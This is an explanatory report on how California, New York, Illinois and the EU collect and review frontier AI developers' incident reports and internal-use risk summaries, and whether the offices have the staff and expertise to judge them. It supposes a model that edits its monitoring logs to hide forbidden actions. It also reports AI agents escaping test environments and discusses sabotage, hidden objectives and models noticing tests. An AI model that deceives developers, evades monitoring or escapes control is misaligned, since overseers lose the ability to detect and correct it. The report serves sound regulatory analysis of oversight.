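# How Regulators Use Frontier AI Developers' Incident and Risk Disclosures

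## What do regulators receive from frontier AI developers, and which office receives it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models know much more about them than any government does, because they run the tests, use the models in-house before release, and usually hear first when something goes wrong. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law requiring developers to share some of this knowledge with regulators or the public. Together, the laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government office, submit summaries of certain risk assessments, and publish accounts of how they manage the gravest risks. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so we can't yet judge how they work in practice.

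The three state laws share most of their terms, and whole paragraphs carry over word for word. The first, from September 2025, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) described as modelled on the other two.

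### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The number of operations is a rough proxy for capability. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a risk framework and file summaries of their internal risk assessments, and only they are subject to the law's civil penalties.

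The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents applies more broadly. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of their revenue. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

*Catastrophic risk* is the central concept in the state laws. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or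 user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident*, which in California has four branches:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
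2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three branches all require actual harm. For example, the theft of a leading model's complete weights would not trigger a report under the first branch if nobody was hurt. Only the fourth covers near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and only if the developer judges that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

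The bill originally covered more incidents. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July 2025, described a draft that counted any unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer even without any showing of increased risk. The committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, shows that legislators had since limited certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". The committee lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then copied the narrowed version, and break-ins by AI agents in 2026 tested its limits.

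California's whistleblower chapter keeps some of the older wording. Its definition covers theft of a model's weights if the theft damages property, even if the model is not a frontier one. This wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand what the company has to report.

The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even without stolen weights or loss of control. A model that deceived its developer but hurt no one might meet the fourth branch of California's test, but would not obviously meet the EU's.

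### What arrives, and what anyone can read online

SB 53 allows an incident report to be only a few sentences long. The law requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, to set up a reporting channel that collects four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include the name of the model, the cause, or what the developer has done about it. Cal OES could presumably ask for more on its form, and a developer may amend its report later.

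California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer sends that notice to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, so the office that collects ordinary reports may not be the first to learn of the most serious incidents.

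Regulators also receive periodic filings that are not tied to any particular event. Large frontier developers use their own models inside the company, often before the public sees them, for work that may include writing software or building the next model. Because outsiders cannot observe that use, the state laws require an *internal-use risk summary*, a confidential summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house. It is due every three months by default. In California, the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois the receiving office has to agree to the alternative. In each state, the filing summarises whatever assessment the developer has made by its own methods.

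California's July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The final law instead requires them to send a summary to Cal OES.

Developers publish their longest documents instead of sending them to the receiving office. A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk and covers ten topics, ranging from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased weights. With each new frontier model it must also publish a transparency report, which summarises the model's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. Under SB 53, state officials read frameworks on the company's website, as the public does.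 New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. However, California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement, lists the added detail among New York's improvements on California.

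Members of the public and developers' employees can also report to regulators. In all three states, the public can report critical safety incidents through the same channel as developers, but the offices are required to review only the developers' reports. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the California Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Illinois has a similar provision that also protects reports to its emergency agency. The RAISE Act sets up no channel for employees.

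New York and Illinois will each have a register of large frontier developers. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that gives its business names, addresses, principal owners and three contact people. The office that receives the statements publishes a list of the companies that have filed. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so Cal OES has no statutory list of the companies that must report to it. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the state will receive a redacted copy of each audit.

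| | Receiving office | What it gets | Deadline | Confidential? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** (SB 53) | Cal OES; the Attorney General for employee reports | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Incidents: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent. Summaries: every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Yes, exempt from the Public Records Act | 1 January 2026 |
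| **New York** (RAISE Act) | An office within the Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; disclosure statements | Incidents: 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. Summaries: every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | Incident reports and summaries exempt from the state's freedom of information law | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois** (SB 315) | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also gets incident reports and audits | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; disclosure statements; redacted audit reports | Incidents: 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. Summaries: every three months or on a schedule the agency agrees to | Incident reports, summaries and unredacted audits exempt from the Freedom of Information Act | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January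 2028 |
| **European Union** (AI Act) | The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident reports, with possible corrective measures; technical documentation on request | Incidents: "without undue delay" | Yes, a duty of confidentiality binds officials | 2 August 2025 |

The California Legislature justified exempting these reports from public-records law by finding that publishing them might endanger the public or interfere with handling an incident. Two of the copied exemptions cite the wrong section. New York's cites section 1421 of its law for internal-use assessments, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Illinois's cites Section 30 for employee reports, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Both look like drafting errors.

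California could stop receiving incident reports without passing a new law. Cal OES may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule then complies with the state one, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. New York allows the same substitution, but developers who rely on it must send the state office a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities.

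### How the reports came to Cal OES

California's legislators considered two other recipients for AI developers' reports before choosing an emergency-services office. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its less demanding successor, SB 53, had no new agency. As of July 2025, the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who would review them, bring any lawsuit, and write regulations to keep the definition of a covered developer up to date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that the Attorney General also publish an annual anonymised summary.

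By September, the reports were to go to Cal OES. The Attorney General had also lost the rulemaking power, and the Department of Technology would instead send the Legislature annual recommendations about definitions. The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these concessions but not the transfer of incident reports, so it is unclear whether opponents asked for the transfer.

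Under the July draft of SB 53, a developer would have reported incidents directly to the office that could sue it. The final law has developers report to Cal OES instead, and only the Attorney General can sue. One argument for this arrangement is that companies may be franker with a body that has no power to punish them. However, the Attorney General may never see the reports, because the law permits Cal OES to pass them to appropriate state agencies but does not require it to.

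Illinois also uses its emergency agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, but developers there must send each incident report to the Attorney General as well. New York gave the work to a new office within its regulator of banks and insurers. The statute doesn't name the office, which is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT must consider forwarding reports to the Attorney General, a provision that is stronger than California's but weaker than Illinois's.

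Within Cal OES, the cybersecurity staff appear to receive the material. On the agency's website, the page that leads to the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, is listed under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to the page, developers and members of the public can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially.

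### What the laws want the reports for

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The July committee analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the same difficulty. According to the report, measures that governments take early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

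After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations. The bill is meant to address the dilemma by gathering evidence. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The California Legislature found that companies study their own technologies internally and that access to what they learn would increase public trust. It also found that voluntary disclosure had been inconsistent and insufficient, and that government therefore needed mandatory, standardised reporting.

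California's Legislature found that timely incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Senate reused the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". The omission isn't strong evidence that New York wanted its government to do less, since it gave its office broader powers than Cal OES has. Whether a government does all three is still a fair test of an information law, because collecting reports doesn't reduce uncertainty unless the government uses them.

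Regulators can use this material in six ways, and the statutes provide for them very unevenly. The most urgent is immediate response, which the 24-hour rule supports by requiring developers to alert police or public safety agencies. Next is enforcement, where the Attorney General can use a report, or the failure to file one, as evidence in a civil action. A third use is early warning, which means noticing across several reports that a new hazard is growing. The findings of the California and New York laws mention early warning, but the only related duty in the operative sections is to review each developer's incident reports.

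All three states require an annual public report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In each state, the office may, but need not, send incident reports to other parts of government, including federal agencies. The reports can also inform rulemaking, where the states differ most. DIGIT may write regulations and consider new reporting duties, including information about what happened after an incident. The annual reports in New York and Illinois must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Cal OES can designate a federal substitute for California's reporting rules, but SB 53 gives it no general power to rewrite them.

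## What happens to a report after it is filed?

Each of those six uses depends on an official reading the reports. A government office can handle them in two broad ways. Under *passive filing*, the office stores each report, and nobody has to analyse it or respond. Under *active review*, staff assess each report, question the developer, compare the report with others and record a decision. California's law falls somewhere between the two because it requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but doesn't define a review or specify what should follow.

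### One report in California

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to write software inside the company. An engineer discovers that the model has been editing the logs used to monitor it and has hidden several forbidden actions. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. The developer decides that the model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has materially increased, so the event meets the fourth branch of California's definition. The developer has 15 days from the discovery to report it to Cal OES.

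Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has deceived it by altering logs. Its report could be a short paragraph containing the four required items: the date, an explanation that the deception increased catastrophic risk, a sentence or two about the altered logs, and confirmation that the incident involved internal use. An official reading this wouldn't know how long the model had been altering the logs, what it had hidden, or whether the company was still using it. The developer may well find all of this out over the following weeks, but the California Legislature made amendments optional, so the developer may never add these details to the report.

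SB 53 says Cal OES "shall review" the report, which could probably mean anything from a two-minute read to a two-month investigation. The law sets no deadline for the review. The nearest thing to one is the annual public summary, which covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous edition. If Cal OES hasn't reviewed a report by then, the incident is left out of that year's summary, and the law attaches no other consequence to the delay.

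SB 53 also does not require Cal OES to acknowledge the report, tell the developer what it concluded, or record its reasons. It does require large developers to give employees who handle these risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The developer must normally share these disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer who reported the altered logs through that channel could therefore expect monthly updates, but her employer might never hear back from the state after reporting the same logs.

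Cal OES has even more freedom with other filings. It "may" review incident reports from the public. This discretion is reasonable because anyone can use the portal, and many submissions may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no provision for reviewing internal-use risk summaries. Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit them, protect them from unauthorised access, and restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know". It could therefore lawfully store these summaries without reading them, even though they are the documents most likely to discuss unreleased models.

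Cal OES may be studying every filing. On the web page that leads to its portal, it lists what people can submit but does not explain who reads the submissions, how quickly, or whether the sender will get a reply.

### What New York adds

The New York State Senate kept California's four items and its review clause almost word for word. DIGIT also has no deadline for its reviews and no duty to reply or to review internal-use risk summaries. New York's 72-hour rule speeds up only the developer's reporting, so a report could reach DIGIT within three days and then go unreviewed for months.

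New York does, however, make active review easier for an office that wants to do it. Each large frontier developer must name a contact and two backups to receive the office's inquiries, while SB 53 doesn't require developers to name anyone. New York's clause doesn't require anyone to answer the inquiries, though whether the state could compel answers in some other way is a separate question. Large developers must also cover the cost of administering the law, in proportional shares, so more careful reading by DIGIT wouldn't have to compete with other state spending. California has no equivalent levy.

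The two states also differ on whether the office that receives the internal-use risk summaries can share them with other government bodies. New York expressly allows DIGIT to do so. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. Cal OES might have authority to share the summaries under another law, but SB 53 doesn't provide it.

DIGIT has begun to fill gaps through guidance. It opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae, and has made clear that a 24-hour warning to the police or another safety agency does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. This had been ambiguous because both statutes make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a developer could read to mean that one urgent call to the police is enough. In California, a developer could still argue that Cal OES need not receive a report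 of the most dangerous incidents.

According to the National Law Review, the guidance also requires developers to submit internal-use risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless they agree on another schedule with DIGIT. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April, so an assessment finished in early January could be almost four months old when it arrived. This is fast enough to track how companies' views of their own models change, but too slow to warn anyone about a model that a company is about to use more widely.

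In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, Infobae reports. Developers already publish those frameworks, and Infobae does not mention a role for the centre in reviewing the confidential filings. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, and more staff will follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

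### What active review would involve

SB 53 leaves Cal OES to design its own process for reviewing reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and importance to decide which get further work. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. If nobody reviews the reports, the state is relying on those claims without checking them. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES.

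The case of the altered logs illustrates what a full review might look like. Cal OES would start by acknowledging the report, ideally on the day it arrived, and giving the developer the name of an official to contact. This takes almost no effort and creates a record of when the state learned of the incident, which would matter if something worse happened later.

Next, an official would sort the report by severity and novelty. Severity covers the harm so far, the harm that could follow, and whether the danger is continuing. If a model were still out of its developer's control, for example, the official should call the company at once rather than queue the report. Novelty means whether anyone has seen this kind of event before. The altered logs hurt nobody, so an office that sorted by severity alone might rank the report last. Yet if no earlier report described a model tampering with its own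 monitoring, it could be the most informative filing of the year, particularly if other developers rely on similar logs. Novelty deserves extra weight because the few near misses that SB 53 covers will tend to look minor beside reports of deaths and injuries.

The four items contain very little that an official could use to sort reports, so triage would usually have to begin with questions. The official might ask which model was involved, whether it is still running, how the company noticed the incident, what the model was hiding and whether other models could do the same. Developers should already have many of the answers. The National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided to report it. If developers follow this advice, an official can ask them for a decent timeline.

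The official would then compare the incident with other filings. Cal OES can see incidents across companies, including those reported in confidence, which a developer's competitors usually don't know about. It can also compare the incident with the same company's earlier claims. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. In its latest internal-use risk summary, the company might have expressed confidence that its monitoring would catch any tampering. The altered logs would then be evidence that this assessment was wrong, as well as an incident in their own right. An official could notice the contradiction only by reading the summary, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do.

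Finally, the official would record a decision and the reasons for it. The office might close the case, keep it open until the developer finishes its investigation, refer it to the Attorney General, or alert another agency. A written decision lets a later official reopen the case when a similar report comes in. Legislators and auditors also need the record to check whether the office read the report and whether it dismissed a warning it should have pursued.

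### Two older systems

Two much larger reporting systems show that reports can accumulate without doing much good. Since the early 2000s, car makers have filed regular early-warning data with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress ordered this after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. The filings include counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, and are supposed to help NHTSA spot defects early.

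The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited NHTSA's work in 2015 and found serious weaknesses. Manufacturers sorted problems into about two dozen broad categories, although a car has thousands of parts. NHTSA did not verify that the data were complete and accurate, and did not follow standard statistical practice when it looked for unusual patterns. It also had only one employee to do the first screening of the hundreds of consumer complaints that arrived each working day.

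But volume doesn't fully explain NHTSA's best-known failure. General Motors fitted some of its cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received important evidence years before GM began its recall in 2014, including a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal 2006 crash that linked the switch's position to the airbags' failure to deploy. In 2007 the agency considered investigating the airbags but decided against it. Officials had the trooper's report and had discussed the airbag problem, but they did not connect them. A duty to review reports would not have been enough to prevent this.

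Banks file far more reports than car makers do. They and other financial firms must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or another financial crime. They filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. No agency could study each one closely, and many probably never get a careful reading.

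Unread reports can still be useful. FinCEN keeps them in a database, which investigators search when they already have a name or an account in mind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and found that most had used banks' reports in their investigations. It is harder to establish what share of the reports ever helps anyone, and in 2022 GAO criticised the Justice Department's statistics on their use.

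Storing reports without actively reviewing them works tolerably well for FinCEN because many outsiders search its files. No similar group searches AI developers' confidential reports, and SB 53 gives outside investigators no right to do so. If Cal OES staff don't study a filing, anyone else is unlikely to find it.

### Why a small system could still fail

The reports that frontier AI developers file won't overwhelm regulators. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters reported that a Stanford University group had recently studied the transparency of 13 AI companies. Some may fall below California's thresholds, but even if all 13 were large frontier developers and filed quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, Cal OES would receive 52 a year, or one a week. One competent person could read them all, though perhaps not evaluate every one.

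Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for leaving developers' filings unread. Other causes seem more likely. One is that nobody has the job of reading them. SB 53 assigns incident reports to Cal OES for review but assigns the internal-use risk summaries to it only for safekeeping. The reports may also contain too little to be worth studying, as with the car makers' broad categories. And an official who notices something alarming has no duty to act on it. Thin content looks like the hardest of these problems for an agency to fix, because it can choose a reader and adopt its own procedures but can't analyse facts it never receives. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the Stanford group and a lead author of the report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the responsible agencies and their resources.

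Cal OES may also get too few reports to learn much from, because the definition of an incident is so narrow. In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems, Newsom asked Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend ways to widen the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He released the resulting proposals on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

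A lower reporting threshold would bring in more near misses, which are often the most useful reports. It would also bring in more trivial reports, so officials doing triage would have to choose which reports to study, not just which to read first. Random Lengths News' account of the proposals covers what companies must do and when the state may intervene, but doesn't mention how officials should handle the extra reports. Widening the definition without deciding how to handle them would move California's system a little closer to NHTSA's.

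### The case for light review

Cal OES has good reasons not to investigate every report. It has to respond to earthquakes and wildfires, and an elaborate review process would be wasteful if only a handful of reports arrived each year. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked report might show an attacker how to exploit a model's weakness.

A short form helps developers report quickly. In the first 72 hours after an incident, a company's engineers should be containing it, and a long questionnaire would take up their time or encourage the company to wait until it had better answers. Early reports are also often wrong, and a regulator that judged companies on the details of their first reports would teach them to say as little as possible.

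I find the most persuasive argument to be that hostile questioning could make developers less candid. Developers decide for themselves whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The company with the altered logs had to judge whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and if it expected weeks of hostile questions, it would have a reason to decide that the risk had hardly changed. California can penalise a large developer for failing to report, but only if the state finds out about the incident. New York's developers may be warier still, because DIGIT must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

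These arguments support short forms and restrained questioning, but they are much weaker as reasons to read reports only briefly. An official can read a report, compare it with earlier ones and record a decision without taking any of the developer's time, and with perhaps one filing a week, the cost to the state would be small. The office could also accept a brief first report and ask for a fuller account once the emergency had passed. DIGIT can consider using its rulemaking power to require this fuller account. Under SB 53 as it stands, Cal OES would depend on the developer choosing to amend its report.

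## Do the receiving offices have the expertise to interpret technical disclosures?

An official could easily read a filing a week, but judging whether its risk assessment is sound is much harder, because the weaknesses usually lie in how the company ran its tests and what it left out. The offices that receive the filings specialise in disasters, cybersecurity and finance. California and New York have begun to add people who know frontier AI, but have publicly named only a few of them.

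### Reading a risk report

Outsiders can't see the confidential filings, but Anthropic has published longer assessments of the same kind. In the first, from October 2025, it examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work inside the company, for example by hiding flaws in code or undermining safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. It based this conclusion partly on tests for harmful goals and partly on safeguards such as monitoring. A regulator who received only the conclusion would have to make several judgements before relying on it.

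Officials reading a clean test result need to judge whether the tests could have caught the behaviour at all. If a model would sabotage one realistic task in 1,000, a developer that gives it 300 such tasks has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no sabotage. The developer would need to run roughly 3,000 tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and running more tests of the same sort wouldn't solve that problem.

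A better check is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the testers find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data, failed. An official who reads that a developer's testers found no hidden goals should ask what the testers could examine, and whether they have ever found a hidden goal in a model that had one.

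The official must also judge whether the safeguards are independent of one another. Suppose an automated monitor misses 10% of sabotage attempts, and so do the engineers who review the model's code. If the engineers review everything and their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, only 1% of attempts get past both. But if they review only what the monitor flags, an attempt gets through if either misses it, and 19% do. A developer could truthfully summarize either arrangement as "two layers of protection, each 90% effective". The model in the earlier example that altered its own logs could defeat every safeguard that relied on those logs.

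Finally, the official has to notice what a disclosure leaves out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. A developer could omit such a disagreement from a one-page summary, along with how many tests were run and which models they covered. If the developer has given a newer model much wider access since the assessment, the summary might not mention that either. An official who has read many risk assessments would look for these details, but a newcomer might not know to ask for them.

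California has few ways to catch a weak assessment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A capable reader at Cal OES could also spot weak assessments, but even an expert can't confirm from a summary that the tests happened as described.

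### Who reads the filings at Cal OES

The filings go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which Cal OES leads. Cal-CSIC's job is to warn organisations about cyberattacks and coordinate the state's response to them. By law, its members include the Highway Patrol, the Attorney General's office and the FBI, according to FindLaw.

Cal-CSIC issued 111 cyber advisories in the year to June 2024, according to Cal OES's *Report to California Legislature Regarding the Budget Act of 2023* (2025). Its staff also checked daily for newly disclosed software flaws, scanned networks for weaknesses and helped organisations recover from attacks. They brought into full operation a forensics laboratory that handles evidence to the standard of federal investigations. These skills suit part of SB 53 very well, because investigating the theft of a model's weights would require preserving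 evidence and tracing the intruder, as after any other break-in. They are much less help in judging whether a test for sabotage was sound.

The centre was already stretched before SB 53 became law. It was still recruiting for two of the 26 positions in its 2023–24 budget request, and Cal OES complained that cybersecurity work had outpaced the state's job classifications for technology staff. Cal OES also expected that analysing threats from generative AI alone would require a 200 percent increase in output. The centre can borrow cyber specialists from the state's Military Department, though they don't necessarily know how to assess a language model. The department has had 42 of them working at Cal-CSIC and elsewhere in state government, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters.

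The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES as a whole would have 1,914 positions and $3 billion. The committee said the SB 53 money would pay for channels for developers and the public to submit material, and didn't mention anyone analysing the material.

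The Attorney General's department did much better, with eight positions and $2.2 million. The bill's history may help explain the difference. In a fiscal analysis of an earlier version, the California Legislature also estimated eight positions for the department, when its work still included reviewing incident reports. That task moved to Cal OES so late that the fiscal analysis left out Cal OES's costs, but the department still requested eight positions.

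The department planned to fill those eight positions with attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The team looks well suited to suing a developer that fails to report, but without AI researchers it would probably have needed the consultants to interpret a sabotage assessment.

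### The advisers from CCST

Cal OES gets its most relevant known expertise from outside the civil service. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the Legislature established in 1988, employs scientists and places them in state agencies. In June 2026 it placed Michael Chen at Cal OES and Justin Norman at the Department of Technology, according to CCST (2026).

Chen came from METR, where he advised leading developers on their risk frameworks and helped review one developer's report on sabotage by AI agents, so he has already done the kind of reading that the internal-use risk summaries require. He also contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, which is good preparation for comparing incident reports. At Cal OES he reports to Matthew Sage, the commander of Cal-CSIC.

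When he took the post, Chen said he looked forward to working with developers "in reviewing assessments of risk from their internal use of frontier models". This is the clearest public sign that someone at Cal OES intends to study the internal-use summaries, though SB 53 doesn't require it. Chen also intends to help the state prepare response plans for frontier AI risks.

The AI science advisor at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) arrived about five months after the law took effect. CCST's advertisement for the job, *AI Science Advisor to California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), didn't appear on one job board until mid-April. Other Cal OES staff may have read the early filings carefully, but the state hasn't named anyone with a comparable background who worked there at the time.

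Norman is a machine-learning engineer with more than 20 years' experience, including at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. He advises the Department of Technology on the definitions and thresholds in California's AI laws and contributes to recommendations for the Legislature. CCST doesn't list incident reports or risk summaries among his tasks, so his role isn't evidence that Cal OES has expert help interpreting them.

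Chen may get more direct help. The advisory programme also places Senior AI Fellows in the two agencies, according to another job advertisement, CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*. Even so, Chen's departure would be a serious loss for Cal OES. A replacement would need to understand both AI testing and government, and would have better-paid options. CCST, a nonprofit, offered $190,000 to $220,000 for the Cal OES role in its *Senior AI Policy & Safety Advisor (Public Sector)*, while leading developers often advertise research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding any company shares.

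### New York's financial regulator

New York gave the work to its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which has long experience with incident reports. Since 2017, DFS has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its current rules also require firms to provide any information DFS requests about an incident and to update DFS on important new facts.

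DFS has shown that it can learn from very few reports. Around the start of 2021, two car insurers told the department that criminals were stealing personal data through the instant-quote pages on their websites. In February it warned the rest of the industry. To do this, its staff had to notice that both companies had described the same method and realise that other insurers had similar pages, which didn't require exceptional programming skill. Comparing reports in this way would also be valuable if two AI developers reported that their models had tampered with logs.

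The department also judges whether companies have competent staff. In January 2025, PayPal agreed to pay DFS $2 million after the department found, among other failings, that the company hadn't used qualified people for key cybersecurity work. DFS can judge this with some authority because it has its own cybersecurity division. It doesn't yet have a comparable record in frontier AI.

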